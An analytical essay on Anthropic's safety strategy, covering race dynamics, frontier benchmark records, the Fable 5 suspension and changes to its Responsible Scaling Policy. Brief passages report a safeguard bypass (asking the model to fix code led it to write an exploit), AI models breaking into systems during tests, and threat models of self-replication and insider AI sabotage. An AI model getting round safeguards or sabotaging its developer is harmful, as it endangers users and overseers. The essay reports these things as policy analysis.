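*Core views* contains little about how rivals would react, but Amodei has addressed this with the idea of a race to the top. He told Fortune (2025) that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy (RSP), which ties a developer's safeguards to how dangerous its models become, and that it hoped others would follow. As he described the race in the podcast, Anthropic adopts a more responsible practice that also gives it a competitive advantage, rivals notice the advantage and copy the practice, and Anthropic then has to find a new one. His example was OpenAI's "model spec", a document setting out how its models should behave, which he thought had a lot in common with constitutional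 AI.

Commercial success matters because companies have little reason to copy a rival that customers ignore. *Two Anthropics*, a commentary on the company, adds that being at the frontier helps Anthropic hire the best alignment researchers and gives it credibility on policy. Amodei also thinks governments move too slowly, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Until laws catch up, the practices of a few companies may be the main restraint on AI development.

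Amodei's mechanism explains only why commercially useful practices spread. A written constitution can make a model more predictable, which customers like, but a promise to withhold a profitable model has no such appeal, so rivals have no obvious reason to copy it. In a note on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak similarly objects that Anthropic doesn't explain why other labs would pay attention to its safety work, or how its founders, funders and employees would resist their own large incentives to accelerate.

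Anthropic replies in part that it also wants regulation, and a law could require costly practices that competition won't lead companies to adopt. But the claim about norms needs its own evidence. The most persuasive evidence would be a rival adopting an expensive safeguard soon after Anthropic did, with no law requiring it.

### The added speed costs less than it gains

Anthropic conceded from the start that safety research on large models might speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. It said it generally didn't publish research that would make AI more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to a transcript in The Singju Post, Amodei said the delay lasted about six months, partly because the company wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI then released ChatGPT. The delay is evidence of restraint,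 although Anthropic was small then and had no established business to protect.

This premise is the hardest to check, since nobody can observe how the past few years would have gone without Anthropic. If rivals kept to their own schedules regardless of what Anthropic released, that would support the premise, but it would count heavily against it if they launched earlier or shortened their safety tests in response.

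The philosophical paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and leaves everyone less time for caution, so it may not even serve the racer's own interests. A laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), offers modest support. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and their unsafe choices reflected early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not only their taste for risk. AI companies may act differently from players in a game, but a strong new competitor might well make others less careful even if it behaves well itself.

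Another objection comes from Anthropic's own writing. *Core views* describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety methods are nearly enough, and catastrophe is unlikely with or without Anthropic. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but hard work can prevent it, so a safety-minded lab does the most good. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control systems much more intelligent than people, so nobody should build them. Anthropic said it should always act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum holds the company to this commitment in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post about Anthropic's strategy and ethics, arguing that if safety is unsolvable, speeding up AI development does harm with almost no benefit.

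Anthropic would answer that if advanced AI can't be made safe, somebody has to show this, and that a frontier developer could gather the evidence and warn others. This works only if the company would recognise that evidence and act on it, but Anthropic admits that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a simple way to think about whether another team makes a race more dangerous. Their model has these parts:

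- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability. Each team draws it at random between 0 and *μ*, and a high *μ* means that ability matters more than risk-taking.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

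When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all settle on a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, because no team can then gain by changing its safety alone. With two teams, and *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01. Half of those extra wins would end in disaster, so its chance of winning without a disaster would rise by only 0.005. But the team already wins half the time, and the chance of disaster in those wins would rise by 0.01, which cancels the gain.

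Adding a third team of the same kind lowers safety to 0.33 and raises the risk to 67 per cent. Each team now wins only a third of the time, so it has less to lose by reducing safety.

The third team can still lower the risk if it reduces the enmity between teams. With three teams, the risk drops below the original 50 per cent once enmity falls below two-thirds, and it is 33 per cent at an enmity of 0.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that sharing the prize could reduce enmity. If every team promised half its winnings to causes that all of them valued as much as their own success, enmity would halve. The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth is a weaker version of this, because rivals haven't joined it.

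### When an extra careful team helps

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams choose their safety in the same way, so we have to extend their model to include a team that is careful on principle. Suppose the third team fixes its safety at 0.9 whatever the others do. It may have the same average capability as the others, or a head start that adds 0.5 to its capability. The other two teams adjust their safety in response, except where noted in the table.

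| Third team | Safety of the other two | Third team's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – | 50.0% |
| Behaves like the others | 0.33 | 33% | 66.7% |
| Careful, equal capability | 0.47 | 6% | 50.4% |
| Careful, with a head start | 0.35 | 29% | 48.7% |
| Careful, with a head start; others don't react | 0.50 | 43% | 32.7% |
| Careful, with a head start; others copy its safety | 0.90 | 79% | 10.0% |

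A careful third team without a head start rarely wins, and the others cut their safety slightly in response, so the risk rises a little. A head start makes it a serious contender, but most of the benefit disappears because its rivals take bigger risks to keep up. In both cases, the third team lowers the risk only if its safety exceeds theirs by more than 0.5. The risk falls much more when rivals keep their safety unchanged or follow its example. In the model, the argument for a careful company at the frontier depends far more on how rivals respond than on the company's own caution.

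The model treats AI development as a single race and assumes that safety always slows a team down, although some safety work also makes products better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows for safety knowledge that builds up over time. In an illustrative scenario not drawn from data, the chance of catastrophe when labs race at full speed is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

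If one of the three labs nearly stops its capability research, the others slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57 per cent. A rule that held all three to the same low level would cut the risk to 6 per cent. The exact percentages mean little, but at each level of restraint Gan tests, one lab's restraint achieves only 27 to 30 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Gan also finds that spreading safety norms has limited value if nobody restrains speed. When every lab raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs race faster and the risk falls only to 54 per cent.

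Other models differ on whether fear of a shared disaster slows developers down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hurts every developer equally, whoever causes it, so its severity doesn't affect their choice between waiting and deploying. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, the danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved ahead of safety research. The firms race when the danger is low, and racing stops making sense for either of them when it is high enough. In between, they could end up racing or pacing themselves.

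The disagreement seems to be about whether a firm's restraint makes disaster less likely. A company that is convinced AI is coming anyway will tend to think its restraint changes nothing, and that belief can keep a race going.

### Do rivals follow?

Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies committed to testing models for dangerous abilities and tightening safeguards when a model crossed a threshold. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Meta and xAI have since published frameworks too.

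The sequence fits Amodei's story, but a common cause could also explain it. The idea for the RSP came from the group now called METR, which was promoting such policies to the whole industry, and Anthropic credited the group at the time. The British government also asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. More recently, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) links a round of new and updated frameworks to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Anthropic probably made such policies easier to adopt by showing that a commercial developer could operate under one, but companies had other reasons to write them.

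Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) both signed the Seoul commitments, but in July 2026 the institute was still urging each of them to publish a full framework.

The promises that require the most sacrifice have fared worst. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established a durable replacement.

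OpenAI loosened its rules first, saying in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic gave up its own unilateral pledge in February 2026. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, or both may have been responding to the same competition. Either way, a race to the top should have pulled OpenAI towards Anthropic's position on the promise that mattered most, but Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's instead.

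The best evidence that rivals imitate Anthropic came in September 2026, when Amodei called for pacing and Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged that his company would match the commitment. The promise was specific and potentially uncomfortable, and OpenAI made it quickly, in explicit response to Anthropic and with no law requiring it. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to act, after AI models broke into companies' systems during tests that summer. The pledge alone also doesn't show that OpenAI will admit evaluators.

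If the evaluators do arrive, they could help with more than safety tests. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms struggle to sustain a slowdown when a rival can build up hidden capabilities before anyone notices. Armstrong and colleagues, however, find that teams in a one-off race generally take more risks when they know each other's abilities. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the position of today's AI companies because its firms can respond to each other over time.

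Later that September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for external auditors or evaluators at each company. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. The accord also makes Anthropic's influence harder to isolate, since the companies now share a government-sponsored commitment.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

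Anthropic ranks first among nine companies in the Summer 2026 index, with a C+. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, with a cut-off of 3 June. The table shows five of the nine companies.

| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
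| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

The grades describe how companies behave, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that they do not certify how safely any particular model works in use. They also reward openness, since more than a quarter of the indicators concern information sharing, where Anthropic has its highest grade. Its lowest is for existential safety, which concerns the danger its founders set out to reduce. The reviewers judged the whole industry's efforts in that area "entirely inadequate". They also criticised Anthropic's military work and urged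 it to restore the pause commitments it had dropped.

Anthropic leads its closest rivals by a fairly small margin. Its score of 2.66 is just below a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 is just below a C+.

Most grades in the Future of Life Institute's index have not risen, which suggests that rivals are not following Anthropic's example. Eight of the nine companies were also graded in the previous edition, in late 2025. Since then, Meta's grade has risen, three have stayed the same and four, including OpenAI's, have fallen. Six months is a short time, though, and expert panels may become stricter as the technology grows more dangerous. One sign of healthy competition is that OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, because it runs a broader range of tests and works with a more diverse set of outside testers.

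## Has Anthropic kept from advancing the frontier?

Many of Anthropic's early supporters believed it had promised to stay slightly behind its rivals. None of its known published statements contains such a promise. The evidence for it is a vaguer passage from 2023 and several people's recollections of what Anthropic's leaders and staff told them. By June 2026 Anthropic had released a model that ranked first on two well-known measures of AI capability. It plainly hasn't stayed behind, but it is harder to say whether it broke a promise.

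### Published statements and private assurances

In *Core views*, Anthropic said it kept most of its capabilities research unpublished because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This policy applied only to publishing research, so a company could follow it and still sell the best model in the world. Anthropic added that it tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" even when it published nothing. As an example, it cited the first Claude, which it had held back in 2022. It said it began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

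This suggests that in 2022 Claude was ahead of anything the public could use, although outsiders can't check by how much. Futurism, a technology site, accuses Amodei of "mythologizing" the decision to hold it back. Even on Anthropic's own account, the restraint was limited. The company withheld Claude while a release would have advanced the public frontier, then released it when that was less true. It didn't commit to doing the same with later models.

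The private assurances went further. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, got the impression from what Amodei told him that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, got the same impression from Amodei.

Anthropic's staff apparently said similar things. A footnote to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes an employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, as saying that the company wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". In a comment on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum copy of the 2023 statement, a reader recalled another employee saying in conversation that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack so that its research stayed relevant, "but not at the actual front".

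None of these reports is a transcript. The forum post describes an impression, and the reader introduced the employee's words with "something like". But the reports are fairly consistent, and two quite different people drew the same conclusion from talking to Amodei.

But one Anthropic employee who joined the later argument said that, before taking the job, they had never understood the company to be ruling out advances in the state of the art. They thought the strategy was to consider carefully when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. The forum post criticizes Anthropic for not clarifying its commitments even after a public row about them.

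### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic's models were well behind the frontier in 2023, so the company was hardly advancing it. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, scores 119.5 on it, while GPT-4, which OpenAI released four months earlier, scores 126.2.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, saying that it set "new industry benchmarks" and that Opus, the most capable version, beat its peers on most common tests. People who had believed in the promise were surprised, and some felt deceived.

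Whether Claude 3 advanced the frontier is a separate question from whether Anthropic had misled anyone. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points on the index, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The record was rising by about 6 points a year at the time, so 0.3 points is roughly three weeks of progress. Anthropic's defenders pointed out that Claude 3 was little better than the year-old GPT-4 on most tests, and worse than a newer version of it on some. Anthropic could have launched Claude 3 without breaking a promise not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier, though its marketing had done little to encourage that reading.

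Many of the critics objected to the company's lack of candour rather than to the release itself. "Most of us agree with you that deploying Claude 3 was reasonable," one of them wrote in the discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the release. Another commenter thought Anthropic should communicate more clearly, but blamed a "telephone game" in which people had repeated its statements without the qualifiers.

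The qualifiers matter, but Anthropic stood to gain if people overlooked them. An AI company that promised not to push the frontier would appeal to researchers and donors who feared a race, and it could impress outsiders too. In 2023 Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic on this point, and the paper contributed to Altman's attempt to remove her from the board.

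Some critics also cited a report that Amodei had told investors he hoped for a lead so large that nobody could catch up. They argued that he could hardly have meant both this and his assurance to Moskovitz that Anthropic wouldn't seek a meaningful lead. A defender replied that the statements were compatible, because a company can get far ahead without releasing its best model. That is true, and a hidden lead might provoke rivals less than a public one. But it would still advance the frontier, and outsiders would be less able to tell how dangerous the models had become.

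### Near the front but not at it

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a clearer advance in June 2024. It raised the record on Epoch's index by 1.2 points, more than two months of progress at the pace of the time, and held it for 84 days. OpenAI then introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. One of them, o1-mini, raised the record by 6.6 points.

For almost 21 months after that, no Anthropic model led the index. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, as the RSP required, but scored four points below OpenAI's o3. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored about a point higher.

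By this measure, Anthropic spent most of two years roughly where the unnamed employee had said it wanted to be, close behind the leaders. There is no sign that this was deliberate. To stay in second place on purpose, Anthropic would have had to withhold better models, and it never claimed to be doing this with any Claude model in 2025.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a better model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay on the company, Anthropic said the model could find thousands of unpatched security holes in every major operating system. Anthropic therefore limited access to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model to defend software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

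The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Much of the world depends on their software, so they are sensible choices on safety grounds. All three also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic.

The restriction probably cost Anthropic money. For about two months it couldn't sell its most capable model to ordinary customers. It also had to develop safeguards for a wider release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the final month by moving staff from other teams.

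But the restriction may have helped the business too. A model too dangerous to sell is good publicity, and early access gives large customers a reason to work closely with Anthropic. Most rivals couldn't test or imitate the model, although Google, which is both a rival and an investor, was a partner. Computing capacity was still a concern when Anthropic planned the pricing of its next model, so it might not have had enough to offer Mythos Preview to everyone.

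The safety reason alone justifies the decision. If the model could do what Anthropic said, giving everyone access at once would have been reckless. But because the decision also benefited Anthropic commercially, it is weak evidence of how the company would act if caution had no such benefit.

Anthropic advanced the frontier by building Mythos Preview, even though it restricted the model, and the announcement showed every rival that such a model was possible. In 2022, Anthropic had kept Claude's abilities fairly quiet. Staying quiet in 2026 would have been harder to defend because software makers needed a warning, but the announcement was still the kind of demonstration of frontier capabilities that *Core views* had treated with caution.

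An earlier example comes from the founders' time at OpenAI. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version of GPT-2, which it considered too dangerous, and released it in stages over the rest of the year. Amodei led the research team that built the model. Jack Clark, another future founder of Anthropic, was OpenAI's policy director and argued publicly for holding it back. The public waited months for the full GPT-2, and about two months in 2026 for a model of the same class as Mythos Preview.

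### Who suspended Fable 5?

That model was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of Glasswing partners received, but its safeguards are much stronger. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and block any that might help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would probably reach something harmless.

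Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans.

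The order came from the Commerce Department, according to the newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout*. It was an export control, a rule governments use to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of such controls on AI.

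Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order, perhaps unintentionally. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. According to Anthropic, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic tested the method on other models and concluded that it revealed nothing special about Fable 5. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same demonstration. Almost all of this account comes from Anthropic, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. If the tests were sound, though, the report was a poor reason to treat Fable 5 as more dangerous than models already on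 sale.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic and several Glasswing partners also began drafting a common scale for judging how serious such a bypass is. One criterion is how much the bypass lets a user do that existing tools can't, and Anthropic says this one would have scored very low.

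Anthropic complied with the suspension order but opposed it, so the suspension is not evidence of restraint by the company. Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", though people who want AI to slow down might not see that as a drawback.

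Competition soon made it hard for Anthropic to limit access to Fable 5, because rivals had models nearly as good. Anthropic had planned to remove the model from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, because it was worried about computing capacity. In mid-July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the reversal mainly to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out on 9 July.

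### How often has Anthropic led?

The table uses the index scores that Epoch AI published with data from 1 September 2026. It gives the gap between each of Anthropic's main models and the best rival at the time, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Released | Score | Best rival | Gap | Days holding the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 119.5 | GPT-4, 126.2 | −6.7 | 0 |
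| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 126.5 | GPT-4, 126.2 | +0.3 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | GPT-4o, 128.8 | +1.2 | 84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | o1, 142.7 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | o3, 147.1 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | −3.1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
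| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | +0.8 | 84 by 1 September |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | −0.1 | 0 |

From the start of 2024 to 1 September 2026, 17 models set a new record. OpenAI made 12 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. Anthropic's models held the record for 208 of those 974 days, a little over a fifth of the time, while OpenAI's held it for about three-quarters. (Epoch dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, a few days before its launch, which slightly lengthens Anthropic's total.) The record rose by 36.3 points over the period, and Anthropic's models contributed 2.3 of them.

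Fable 5's place in this count is uncertain. An earlier edition of the index, which Epoch AI used to compare how long models had led, put Fable 5 at 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3. Epoch recalculates the scores as it adds tests and models, so a gap this small can reverse. Without Fable 5, Anthropic would have two records and 124 days at the top, or about 13 per cent of the time. Fable 5 was also unavailable for 18 of its 84 days at the top.

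Its lead probably ended soon after 1 September, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month. GPT-5.6 Sol had been only 1.4 points behind Fable 5 on Epoch's index, and Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 also came out in September, too late to be included in Epoch's data.

Anthropic's models do better on other measures, which is a worse result for anyone who wanted the company to stay behind. In June, Fable 5 was nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model on Artificial Analysis's index. On a test in which AI systems carry out longer tasks, with human performance set at 1,000, Fable 5 scored 1,818. Claude Opus 4.8, which trailed on Epoch's index, scored 1,638, while GPT-5.5, a leading OpenAI model, scored 1,531.

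Epoch's June 2026 edition also has no score for Mythos Preview, perhaps Anthropic's largest advance in AI capabilities. And a company can speed up a race without ever leading it. If GPT-5.6 Sol could push Anthropic into offering Fable 5 more widely, a Claude model scoring one point below OpenAI's could presumably put pressure on OpenAI too.

### A broken promise or a changed policy?

The case that Anthropic broke a promise rests on what it led people to believe. Its chief executive apparently left an investor and a writer with the same specific understanding, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, and its staff gave others a similar impression. The company benefited from this reputation, then launched Claude 3 and boasted about its performance without explaining how the launch fitted with those assurances. People who had trusted Anthropic could reasonably feel that it had stood by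 the promise only while doing so helped the company.

In Anthropic's defense, nobody has produced a written commitment, and the forum post reporting the assurance calls it "not a hard public commitment". Anthropic said openly in 2023 that safety research must not fall far behind the frontier. The reported wording also allowed advances that weren't meaningful, and by Epoch's measure Claude 3 Opus made almost no advance.

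On the evidence, Anthropic more likely gave a misleading impression than broke a formal commitment. Amodei may have been describing an intention that Moskovitz and Gwern heard as a commitment. But he knew that people like them cared a great deal about Anthropic's attitude to the race. The company had plenty of time before Claude 3 to correct them, which would have taken only a sentence, and it still had good reason to do so afterwards.

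Anthropic also did not change its policy openly. The employee who never had the impression that Anthropic had made a promise said the strategy became more definite after the RSP appeared in September 2023. Anthropic would now build and release more capable models as long as it met the safety conditions it had written for itself. The policy was coherent and public, but Anthropic never said it replaced an earlier aim of holding back. Readers had to infer that the main limit now concerned safeguards rather than whether a model advanced the frontier.

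By 2026 Anthropic was more direct. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, defended loosening the RSP, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports. When the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 that June, Anthropic promised the government early access to any model that would "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The wording is close to what Moskovitz remembered, but Anthropic now expected to make such advances.

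## How have its written safety commitments changed?

Once Anthropic began releasing models that led the field, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) became the main written limit on what it would build. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It has revised the policy eight times since. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic must publish its safety plans and risk assessments, but it promises to hold back only in certain circumstances, all of which depend on its rivals.

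### The policy of 2023

The first RSP sorted both models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it could give serious help to someone planning a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The procedure, much of which Anthropic describes in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), went roughly as follows:

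1. Anthropic wrote tests for the abilities that would put a model at the next level, and its board approved them in advance.
2. Staff ran the tests each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as computing power, so three times the computing power and methods three times as efficient make a ninefold increase.
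3. The testers spent about 1 per cent as much computing power again on drawing out everything the model could do, because a model that performs badly on a test may only need better instructions.
4. If a model reached the next level, Anthropic had to have that level's safeguards in place before it went further.

Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning when a model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous, so that the company would have time to finish its safeguards. If the danger started at 60 units, for example, the tests should give a warning from 10 units upwards. A model tested at 9 units would pass, and the next test, at 36 units, should give a warning while the model was still well short of 60.

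Anthropic originally committed to pausing training if its safeguards weren't ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had followed its own rules. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe. The missing buffer matters far more than the delay, because without it a model could pass a test and still be close to having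 dangerous capabilities.

### Claude Opus 4.6 goes through the procedure

By February 2026 Anthropic had replaced many of the details of its commitments, but it still had to compare each new frontier model with a set of thresholds. The threshold that caused the most trouble for Claude Opus 4.6 was AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the most pressing ways a model with the wrong aims could do harm and explains what the company has done about them.

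Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

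The procedure therefore produced a risk analysis that customers had not asked for and the threshold did not yet require. It also left the company to decide a close question when one answer meant more work. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

### What changed in each version

The latest rewrite of the commitments has drawn the most criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, but thanks it for admitting this in advance. The table lists the main changes since 2023. Objections listed without a named critic are ones that a critic could fairly make.

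| Version | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Test at least every three months | Test at least every six months | Short intervals made teams rush | Anthropic had just missed the old deadline |
| 2.0 | Fixed tests with a sixfold buffer | A case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests date quickly, and the science can't yet support a precise buffer | Outsiders can check a fixed test more easily than an argument |
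| 2.0 | Early signs of self-replication trigger ASL-3 | They trigger more testing and faster preparation | Such abilities did not call for ASL-3 | Judgement replaces an automatic trigger |
| 2.0 | No threshold for AI that advances AI research | A new threshold | Progress could outrun efforts to assess it | "Significantly advance" is vague |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the tests for ASL-4 by the time a model reaches ASL-3 | Reconsider every threshold when safeguards go up a level | Thresholds don't group neatly into levels | A model could arrive before Anthropic has worked out what comes next |
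| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | Nobody can recall a stolen model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Don't train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay only under conditions about competitors | A lone pause could put less careful developers in front | thezvi: people relied on the old promise |
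| 3.0 | Lists of required controls for future levels | A "strong argument" that the risk is under control | Lists were too rigid | thezvi: everything now depends on trust |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust has no power to ask for outside review | The Trust can request reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the changelog | The trustees have little technical expertise |
| 3.4, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see the full risk reports | At least 200 employees see them | Some of the information is too sensitive for a growing staff | Fewer people can notice that the public version misleads |

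Some of these changes made the policy stricter. Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company ought to revise a new kind of policy as it learns from running it. But one of the two lessons Anthropic drew from its first year was that it "needed to incorporate more flexibility", and the later versions are more flexible. An outsider with access to the test results could have worked out in 2023 whether Anthropic had to stop, but by 2026 would have had to judge the quality of Anthropic's reasoning.

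### Theft by insiders

ASL-3 security is mainly meant to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

Until the spring of 2025, the ASL-3 standard did not require protection against one kind of thief, the "highly sophisticated state-compromised insider", meaning a highly skilled employee working for a hostile government. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered any sophisticated insiders or any state-compromised ones. This made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it, when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.

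Anthropic called for ASL-3 because it worried about two threats, and it argued that neither depended much on insiders. The first was that large numbers of people might get help with weapons from an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, seemed more likely to cause this than theft, and few employees could steal the weights. The second was that an AI system might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the system.

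The argument about sabotage is sound, but the one about weapons is weaker because a stolen model could also reach large numbers of people. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, as it did with Fable 5, but if an employee put the weights on the internet, everyone who downloaded them would permanently have an unguarded model.

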